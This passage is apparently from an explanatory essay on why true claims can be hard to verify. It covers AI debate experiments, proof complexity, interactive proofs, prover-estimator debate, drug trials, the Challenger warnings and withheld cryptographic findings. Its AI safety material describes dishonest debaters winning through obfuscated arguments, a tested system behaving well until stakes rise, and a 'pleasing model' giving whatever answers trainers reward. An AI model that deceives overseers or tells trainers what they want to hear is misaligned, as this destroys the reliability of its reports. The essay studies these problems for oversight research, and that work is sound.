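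Citations alone gave weak protection against a single adviser. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The ratio is about 1.5, within the range of the persuasion experiments in which judges had no check. A citation is useful to a judge who reads the source and can tell whether it supports the claim, but the experiment didn't separate those judges from the rest.

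### When a few checks make judges worse

In a 2026 experiment on AI debates, judges who could check a few facts did worse than judges who could check none, even though it seems obvious that they should do at least as well.

The experiment used page-long descriptions of three invented continents, with their governments, wars and trade. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, read a description and debated questions about it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was either the same model or a much weaker one with 8 billion parameters. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask a fact-checker a limited number of questions. The fact-checker was another copy of the 70B model that could read the description, and it could answer that the text supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't address it.

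The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but incorrectly after asking them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the fact-checker had marked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater as false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied that the text didn't address the question. Its answer was no, which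 made the honest debater look like a liar.

The judge gave such answers too much weight. After reading a debate, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time, or odds of 49 to 1. If the fact-checker is three times as likely to say no to a false statement as to a true one, and a false statement is equally strong evidence against the debater who made it, a single no should reduce those odds to about 16 to 1. The honest side would still have a 94% chance of being right. A judge who treats a no as conclusive will therefore reverse a verdict that was probably correct.

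The other cause accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's cases. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the debater's whole case. Anyone defending a false conclusion can include true statements, so confirming one is little evidence for the conclusion.

With 20 questions, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. This suggests that thorough checking removes the harm, but the sample is too small to be sure. If the dishonest debater still had a 5.3% chance of winning each debate, as it did with five questions, it would lose all 39 about 12% of the time. The result also can't show that 20 questions are better than none, because the judge was almost always right without any.

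The experiment has other limits. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the worlds were invented, so the judges had no background knowledge to help them notice suspicious answers from the fact-checker. A better fact-checker would also avoid many of the errors. But human judges can just as easily misread a fact-check or be impressed by an irrelevant truth, so the same mistakes could occur outside the experiment.

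A check can also mislead when it depends on a tool that leaves something out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an AI assistant that searched an archive for documents dated 1920. The search matched 4,772 documents but displayed only the first 20, and the assistant reported that there were exactly 20. Three AI verifiers compared this answer with the search output. The output misled them when it lacked a notice that the list was incomplete, but all three rejected the answer when the notice was included and nothing else changed.

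Spot checks often miss a rare error, and *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) points out that they are more likely to miss it in a longer document. If one claim in a ten-claim report is false, five random checks have a 50% chance of finding it. Without hiding anything, an AI system can cut that chance to 5% by adding 90 true claims.

More evidence doesn't help a judge who misreads the evidence he already has. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested AI fact-checkers on a set of claims for which evidence was easy to find. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and more elaborate searching didn't improve the verdicts. On another set of claims, the system's rules for validating the AI judge's verdicts lowered its accuracy by at least six percentage points.

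### AI models that rejected a true counterexample

The experiments so far mostly concern judges accepting false claims. AI models made the opposite error when they rejected the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. They had learned from their training data that the problem was open, so a stranger's claim to have solved it looked very improbable to them.

Shortly after the announcement, Cook wrote in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* about asking Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before somebody found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, but it asked for a source. The reply was false but understandable, because Cook's question didn't include the formula. Claude therefore had nothing to check and relied on what it had learned in training.

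Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2026), gave 14 AI models the formula and the three inputs that share an output. None of them could search the web. The results varied widely:

- Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed the counterexample.
- Five rejected it, arguing that the determinant wasn't the same everywhere.
- Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information before it would confirm or deny the claim.
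- MiniMax M3 reached its length limit without giving an answer.

The five models that rejected the counterexample were wrong, since Ramos and colleagues had confirmed it in Isabelle. The models were given a complete and sound demonstration, but they must have made a mistake in the algebra or in their reasoning about it.

Woolf's test gives little support to the idea that the models made mistakes because they didn't believe the claim. He noticed no skepticism in their reasoning about a random person making such a discovery. He then tried to provoke more disbelief by telling the models that his cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard, and he reported that their conclusions were broadly similar. The models may have just been bad at expanding a long polynomial. To find out, someone would have to give them equally difficult determinants unconnected to a famous problem and see whether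 they made fewer mistakes. Each model would also need several attempts, since a single answer may not be typical.

In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes telling an AI system about a map that is a counterexample to a famous open problem. The system didn't believe him, saying that claimed solutions to the problem almost never survive. It then entered the map into a computer algebra program, which gave a determinant of −2, and confirmed that three different inputs produced the same output. After about thirty seconds of computation, it withdrew its objection. This is one person's story, and he was promoting his own verification tool, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

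The AI's initial doubt was reasonable, since almost all such claims are false. But as with the Riemann proof, passing a reliable check can outweigh a very low prior, so the AI could accept this claim and still doubt others like it.

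## Truths that mathematics and computation leave without a short demonstration

A single counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which no number of supporting examples could have proved. Many claims are similarly easier to settle one way than the other. A claimant can show that something exists by producing it, but may have nothing to produce as evidence that it does not exist.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route whose length was much easier to check than to prove the shortest possible. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

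The researchers did this by proving higher and higher minimum lengths. By June 2003 they knew that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 the minimum reached the length of Helsgaun's route. The incomplete result from June would have been enough for most people planning a delivery, because a judge could already be sure that a better route would save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent.

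### NP and coNP

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by whether the answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. A question is in the class *NP* if every true "yes" has such a certificate, and in *coNP* if every true "no" has one. "Is there a round trip through these places shorter than 900,000 units?" is in NP, because the trip is the certificate. Nobody knows whether it is also in coNP.

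Some questions are in both classes. The factors 83 and 97 certify that 8051 isn't prime. Every prime also has a short certificate, as Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975. The certificate for 8053 uses the prime factors of the number just below it, 8052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61, instead of ruling out every possible factor of 8053. So a claim that something doesn't exist sometimes has a short demonstration, but somebody has to discover an indirect reason why it doesn't exist.

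Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If so, some true "no" answers about round trips have no short certificate. A proof that they differ would also settle the more famous question of whether NP is larger than *P*, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. This is because if P and NP were the same, a computer could quickly answer every NP question, and a judge could confirm a "no" by running the program.

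Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3, 2026 that P versus NP was still open. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central NP problem about satisfying a long list of conditions. These algorithms contradict a well-known conjecture about how slow they must be, but as Eurasia Review notes, they don't resolve P versus NP.

### Thirty-two points on a curve

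Elliptic curves provide a current example of a certificate that works in only one direction. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians are especially interested in its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One rational point on this curve is (3, 5), because 5² = 3³ − 2. The line that touches the curve at (3, 5) crosses it at one other point, (129/100, 383/1000), which is also rational. You can get infinitely many rational points from the first by repeatedly drawing lines through the points found so far and reflecting points in the horizontal axis.

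On other curves, one starting point isn't enough to reach all the rest. MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank* defines the *rank* as the largest number of independent rational points that each generate infinitely many others. Points are independent if the line-drawing procedure can't produce any of them, or any multiple of them, from the others. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1.

Elliptic curves of high rank are very hard to find. In 2024 the record rose to at least 29, the first improvement in 18 years, according to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*. On August 20, 2026, Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, raised it to 30, and three days later to 31. By October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32.

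Their certificate fits on one web page, *Rank ≥ 32*, on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's site. It gives the equation and 32 points, most of whose coordinates are whole numbers with dozens of digits. A judge's computer can check that each point satisfies the equation and so lies on the curve. It can then calculate a 32-by-32 table of numbers that measure how the points are related. The table's determinant is zero if the points are dependent, so a calculation precise enough to rule out zero proves that they are independent.

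The list doesn't rule out a 33rd independent point. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mathstodon, says the rank is exactly 32 if two conjectures are true. One is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which relates a curve's rank to the behavior of a certain function. The other is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. For simpler curves, mathematicians can often prove an upper limit that matches the number of points they have found, but nobody has proved that their method always works.

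It is even harder to demonstrate whether ranks have a limit. According to MathWorld, mathematicians traditionally expected no limit, but a 2019 argument based on probability predicts one, with only finitely many curves above rank 21. Each new record rules out some possible limits, but no list of curves, however long, could show whether there is a limit. Either answer would need a proof.

### True statements that have no proof

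The difficulties so far concern proofs that are long or undiscovered. Some true statements have no proof at all in a given formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that this happens in every consistent system that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check.

The halting problem leads to a similar conclusion. If a program eventually stops, a claimant can demonstrate this by saying how many steps it takes, and the judge can run it for that long. Suppose that some system that never proves anything false also contained a proof for every program that runs forever, showing that it does. A computer could then decide whether any given program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, shortest first. Eventually either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. But no procedure can decide this for every program,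 so some programs run forever and the system can't prove that they do. Adding axioms can settle some of these cases, but the same argument applies to the enlarged system.

Proofs can be enormously longer than the statements they prove. If a formula gave the maximum proof length needed for provable statements of a given size, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that length. No procedure can decide this for every statement, so no such formula exists.

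However, a long first proof is only weak evidence that no short one exists. The original Riemann proof took 17 million lines, compared with three for the Jacobian counterexample, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon compressed the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and even 76,000.

### Strings with no pattern

Unprovable truths like Gödel's are common. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician and computer scientist, found a kind of statement that is nearly always true and almost never provable. It concerns strings of bits, such as 0110100, and the shortest program that prints each one. A very short program can print a million zeros, but for a string with no pattern, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

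Counting shows that most strings have no pattern. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits. A program more than 10 bits shorter than such a string has at most *n* − 11 bits, and there are fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs that short. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^10, or 1,024, can be printed by a program that short. If a judge records a million coin tosses, he can be more than 99.9% sure that no program shorter than 999,990 bits prints the results.

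Yet he can't prove it. Suppose a formal system that never proves anything false contained a proof that some particular string needs a program of more than a million bits. Someone could then write the following program:

1. Go through all the proofs in the system, shortest first.
2. Stop at the first proof that some string needs more than a million bits.
3. Print that string.

This program has to include the system's rules and the number one million. If that takes 10,000 bits, then a 10,000-bit program prints a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This contradiction means the proof can't exist. The same reasoning rules out a proof for any threshold well above the length of the search program. A given system therefore has a fixed complexity bound. It can't prove that any particular string exceeds this bound, although almost all long strings do.

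Anyone who finds a short program that produces a string can show it to prove that the string has a pattern. Someone who supplies a million bits and says they have no pattern has no such short demonstration, even if he is right. He may also have chosen one of the rare strings that do have a pattern, such as the output of a short program designed to look random. A judge who needs random bits should toss a coin himself. He still won't have a proof, but the odds will be better than 1,000 to 1 that the bits have no pattern.

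### Checking by asking questions

A judge who asks unpredictable questions can check some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. The standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if you can match up their dots so that the lines match too. A claimant who says two graphs are the same can show the judge the matching. If he says they differ, he would have to rule out every possible matching, and two graphs with 20 dots each have about 2.4 billion billion of them.

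Sometimes there is an obvious difference, such as the number of lines. But a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots, six lines and two lines at every dot, and with large graphs the difference can be much harder to see. The judge can test the claim as follows:

1. He secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. He shuffles the labels on its dots at random and sends the shuffled graph to the claimant.
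3. The claimant says which graph it came from.

This is the color-blind judge's test with graphs in place of balls. If the graphs are the same, the shuffled one contains no information about the coin, so the claimant can only guess and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all 20 rounds. The test fails if the claimant can see the coin.

Scientists were using a similar test long before anyone defined interactive proofs. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher describes a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. He proposes giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and asking her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a one-in-70 chance of getting them all right. Suppose a judge thinks her claim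 has a 1% chance of being true, and that she would never make a mistake if it were. A perfect score raises that chance to 41%. With 24 cups, twelve of each kind, a guesser's chance of a perfect score falls to about one in 2.7 million.

The tea test is weaker on relevance than the graph test, because two shuffled copies of the same graph are mathematically indistinguishable, while cups of tea can differ in appearance or temperature as well as taste. Randomizing the order keeps most accidental differences from correlating with whether the milk was poured first, but not differences caused by the pouring itself. A perfect score shows that the taster can tell the two kinds of cup apart, but showing that she does it by taste requires other precautions, such as a blindfold. The strict version also lacks completeness, because a taster whose ability is real but imperfect fails if she makes one mistake.

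### What questioning can reach

By 1990 computer scientists had proved that questioning works for far more than claims about graphs. The theorem is written *IP = PSPACE*. IP contains the questions for which a judge with limited computing power and a source of random numbers can check a "yes" by questioning a claimant of unlimited power. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and coNP, so a judge can check by questioning that no shorter round trip exists. Because IP and PSPACE are equal, this method can't check anything outside PSPACE.

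The main idea is to turn a claim about many cases into a claim about a sum. Take the condition "x or y is 1", where x and y are each 0 or 1. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so adding its values for all four combinations counts the solutions. The true total is 3. Suppose a claimant says there are no solutions, which would make the total 0.

1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. A claimant who needs them to add up to 0 has to send something false, such as 1 − 2x.
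2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 7. The claimant's formula gives −13, while the correct one gives 8.
3. The judge asks for a formula in y when x is 7. The correct answer is 7 − 6y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, but the claimant needs −13, so he might send −13y.
4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 5, and puts both numbers into the original formula himself. He gets 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, but the claimant's formula gives −65.

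The lie fails because two different straight lines cross at most once. If the judge picks a number at random from a million, a false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing with the correct one there. More complicated conditions produce curves that can cross more often, but still at few enough points for the test to work.

With two variables, the judge could have tried all four combinations. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, but he needs only 100 rounds of questions. Unless the claimant has a shortcut, however, he must add up 2^99 values to give his first answer. That would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion values per second. The theorem therefore guarantees that the judge can carry out the check, but not that a real claimant can do the computation needed to pass it.

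Researchers first used this kind of questioning to check the *permanent* of a table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that no efficient program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies can compute the permanent as the table grows. Quanta Magazine describes the result as a precursor to resolving P versus NP. A judge can thus use simple arithmetic to check a number that no efficient program of this kind could compute.

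### Flaws that nobody can find

Since no real claimant has unlimited computing power, a judge might rely on a second AI system to point out errors. In a *recursive debate*, the claimant divides an argument into smaller claims and an opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this with the challenged claim until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check without reading the whole argument. This works only if the opponent can find the error.

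Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how debate can fail. A dishonest claimant makes a long argument with at least one wrong step, but neither he nor his opponent can tell which step it is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had appeared in practice debates without anyone planning it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a claimant who says that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. He divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. When the opponent challenges one range, the claimant divides it into smaller ranges and says the same about those. Both know he is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the opponent can't say which range contains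 a factor without finding one, which is practically impossible for numbers this large. If the smaller factor has 300 digits and the claimant makes ten ranges each time, an opponent who guesses has to be right about 300 times in a row.

In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test himself, but most long arguments have no such shortcut. A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw will accept obfuscated ones. But if he rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, including a sound one. Spot checks don't help much, because they usually miss a single wrong step among 1,000.

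### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose letting the opponent express doubt without having to locate the flaw. Their protocol has a *prover*, who makes the argument, and an *estimator*, who assigns probabilities:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
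3. The estimator says how likely each combination of the smaller claims is to be true.
4. The prover chooses one of them and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if he has its direction right, and loses points if he has it wrong. He also gets some points at the start for agreeing with the estimator's view of the original claim.

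Suppose an argument has four steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is 75% likely to be right. Under this estimate the argument certainly fails, even though each step is probably sound. The prover can pick a step and say that 75% is too low. Three times in four the step is right and he gains 0.25, and once in four it is wrong and he loses 0.75. On average he gains nothing:

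(3/4 × 0.25) − (1/4 × 0.75) = 0

If all four steps are correct and the prover can defend each of them, he gains 0.25 whichever step he picks. An estimator therefore loses points for doubting a good argument but not for doubting an obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator who can keep the rewards for dishonesty low on average, with computing power not too far above the prover's. The gap depends heavily on how many parts the prover splits an argument into at each stage. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts, which is 4,096 for four parts and more than a billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments with few parts per stage.

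An honest prover can be sure of winning only if he knows the correct answer to every smaller claim that could come up and his argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, an argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

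Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ can be as high as 1,000, and an error rate of 0.1% per step could invalidate the conclusion.

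Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, so the protocol is better suited to claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a reasonable demand when the smaller claims depend on imprecise human judgment. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and later joined as authors.

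The protocol protects the judge against false claims even without stability. But if a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses, because the protocol can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. The judge will therefore reject some true claims, including some that the prover knows to be true and can break into steps he could defend one by one.

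## Truths too slow, too dangerous or too dependent on judgement to demonstrate

Outside mathematics, it can take years to demonstrate that a true claim is true. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google DeepMind's AI system Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, ranked by priority. The top one was that some of the superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés knew this was right because his team had spent most of a decade working it out, but they had not yet published it. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he emailed Google to check that nobody had broken into his computer.

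A scientist without Penadés's unpublished results would have had five plausible explanations and would have needed years of laboratory work to find out which was true. Premise 1 of the four-premise argument fails here because a judge in that position had no practical check. Other insights can't be demonstrated because a different premise fails, and what can replace the demonstration depends on which one.

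### Tests that take years

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the drug. Zuojun Xu, who leads the main trial, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

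An earlier trial gave promising results. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes its design, and Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* ("Drug discovered by AI enters Phase III trial") gives details of the new trial.

| | Phase 2a | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 71 | 320 |
| Comparison | Three dosing schedules and a placebo | One daily dose and a placebo |
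| Length | 12 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Main question | Is the drug safe and tolerable? | Does it slow the yearly loss of lung capacity? |

In the earlier trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. That is a difference of about 119 milliliters, but each group had only about 18 people. If individual changes typically vary by 200 milliliters, two groups of that size will often differ by about 67 milliliters by chance. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three groups, and with more groups, it is more likely that one will do well by chance. With 160 patients in each group, the typical chance difference would be only about 22 milliliters.

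*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of the disease and its treatments, therefore treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients faster by reading their medical records. That may save some time, but measuring a year's decline would still take a year.

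The trial is a good check except for the number of patients it needs. If 90% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 36 and raises a drug's chance of working from 10% to 80%. But testing 1,000 candidate drugs this way would take 320,000 patients, all with the same rare disease.

AI is adding to the backlog of untested hypotheses faster than laboratories can clear it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% reported that their backlog had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. The survey doesn't show how many of the untested hypotheses are true. Companies are building automated laboratories, but Google DeepMind notes that these are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow.

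*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends deciding what to test first by weighing how plausible each idea is, the resources needed to pursue it, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. This is sensible, but a counterintuitive claim starts with a low score for plausibility. If the queue of ideas keeps growing, such a claim may never be tested, which would have the same effect as rejecting it.

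The best remedy is to run a quick test before the slow one. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two himself, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. The test took far less time than a trial in patients would have.

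Suppose ten out of 1,000 ideas are right, and a test in cells passes 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 107 ideas remain for the expensive test, and eight of them are right. The laboratory avoids almost 90% of the expensive tests but rejects two right ideas. The cell test is faster, though less relevant, because a drug that works in a dish may fail in a patient.

### Warnings of disaster

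On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. Their managers overruled them, and NASA launched in colder weather than for any previous shuttle flight. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

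The engineers' warning about the O-rings could be fully tested only by launching the shuttle in the cold. If NASA had waited for a warmer day and the shuttle had flown safely, the engineers would still have been right, but they couldn't have proved it. It would have looked to anyone who didn't understand the O-rings as if they had delayed the launch for nothing. A judge who learns only from outcomes will tend to lose confidence in the people whose warnings he heeds.

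Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 flights, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle's record did little to show which figure was right. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which would happen 79% of the time at a risk of one in 100 and almost always at one in 100,000. That record was therefore only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'.

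Small-scale tests can do much better, because engineers can repeat them and let things fail. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as the joint moves at ignition. The ring had to follow the metal almost immediately to keep its seal:

- At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal.
- At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.
- At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

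This was strong evidence that cold was dangerous, and it was obtained without anyone dying. The remaining dispute was about relevance (premise 4). Gas had also leaked past one of a joint's two rings on a warm flight, so managers could argue that temperature was not the explanation.

A small test is a good substitute for a full-scale one when the danger works the same way at both sizes. For example, a strip of rubber that is stiff in the laboratory will also be stiff on the launch pad. A small test is a poor substitute when the danger appears only at full scale, as with a bank that can survive any one customer withdrawing all her money but collapses if everybody does so at once. It is worse still when whoever or whatever is being tested has a reason to behave well until the stakes rise, like a fraudster who plans to steal $1 million and returns $100 every time he is trusted with it.

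### Evidence that is unsafe to publish

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld both their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

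The companies may well have a demonstration, but they can't safely show it to everybody, so premise 2 fails for the public. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

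Those two attacks also differed in how easy they were to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic could send people the code and let them watch it recover secret keys. The AES attack was a subtle speedup, which a judge can't confirm by watching it succeed. A formal proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. If the December findings also speed up attacks that remain too slow to carry out, even a judge with full access couldn't test them by recovering a key.

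A zero-knowledge proof could hide the method, but it would mean little unless the companies named the algorithm, which would show attackers where to look. They showed the evidence to the US government instead. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also vouched for the discovery before the companies announced it. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that he called it new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms currently in use, but gave no specifics. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed too and that the matter was "a big deal".

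As with proof checkers, a second confirmation adds much only if it comes from people who did the work independently. The public can't tell from these statements how many people examined the mathematics for themselves.

A confirmation also leaves out much of what a judge would learn from the evidence. Three US agencies jointly said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. One of them, the National Security Agency, separately warned of "a significant threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny explains that the statements concern different questions. Attackers may be unable to read encrypted messages today but can store them until they have a method that works. Anyone whose information must stay secret for decades could therefore be harmed before a public demonstration is possible.

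The companies' behavior is further evidence. They had planned to move their systems to the newer standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Moving faster is expensive, so they probably believe what they say. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because quantum computers already gave them a reason to move, and news of such a discovery also advertises their models.

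This kind of secrecy can be temporary. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their findings now and the findings themselves once most systems have moved. Anyone could then check that the text matched the fingerprint, which would show that the companies had known of the weaknesses in 2026. The demonstration would come late, but it would help people decide whether to trust the same companies and agencies next time.

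### Good judgment without reasons

A chess engine may recommend giving up a queen without giving a reason that a person can follow. A doubter can still test the advice by having two other engines play on from that position hundreds of times, with and without the sacrifice. Playing the position himself would be a poor test, because a weak player can easily lose after a brilliant move.

Suppose, ignoring draws, that the move wins 60% of games and the alternative wins 50%. About 230 games will usually give a likelihood ratio of 99, enough to raise the probability that the move is better from 1% to 50%. A computer can play that many games in a day.

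Suppose an experienced adviser tells a company to sell its most profitable division, and can say only that the market feels wrong. The company sells, and does well. If good advice of this kind succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 50%, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Nobody can rerun the decision to try the alternative, let alone do so 230 times. The adviser may be right, but there is no check he can pass, so premise 2 fails.

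A strategist who can't demonstrate that his judgement is right can best support it with his record in similar cases. Paul Christiano, who defended the view that checking is usually easier than producing, points out that people often can't justify an intuition in any other way. A programmer who senses that some code will be hard to maintain may only be able to say that such feelings have usually been right. Her record is good evidence if she has made many such predictions and somebody has counted the failures. The strategist's record is weaker evidence if he has made few earlier decisions, or if they were about markets unlike the current one.

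Experts can sometimes turn part of their judgment into something checkable. Scientists now write instructions for AI agents, called *skills*, that can include some of the craft researchers normally learn through years of practice, such as how to keep a delicate cell line growing. Someone who doubts the instructions can follow them and see whether the cells grow. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that only some of this know-how can be passed on in writing.

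Refusing all advice of this kind also has drawbacks. Christiano imagines a company that decides everything by quick experiments on things it can easily measure, and so uses up whatever it can't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. He also describes an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives an argument that no physicist can follow. People can build the accelerator and see whether it works, but if they reject every design they don't understand, they permanently give up some of the best ones.

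### Facts that only the claimant can reach

In 2020 Christiano introduced the term *inaccessible information* for information that an AI system may have but that people can't reliably extract from it. His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may have formed a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but the developers can't check its answers about her thoughts.

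Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learns to report checkable facts will also report that information correctly. For instance, a model that learns to predict tomorrow's events may also predict next year's well, though he is unsure whether this happens.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has invented machine learning but not Newton's laws of motion. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the planets' positions very accurately. They can check every prediction by looking at the sky and still not learn why planets move as they do.

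The obvious remedy is to train the model to explain itself. Developers could reward it for correct answers to questions they can check and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. Christiano's objection is that this might produce either of two models:

- The honest model puts what it knows about Alice's thoughts into words.
- The pleasing model works out which answer its trainers will reward, and gives that.

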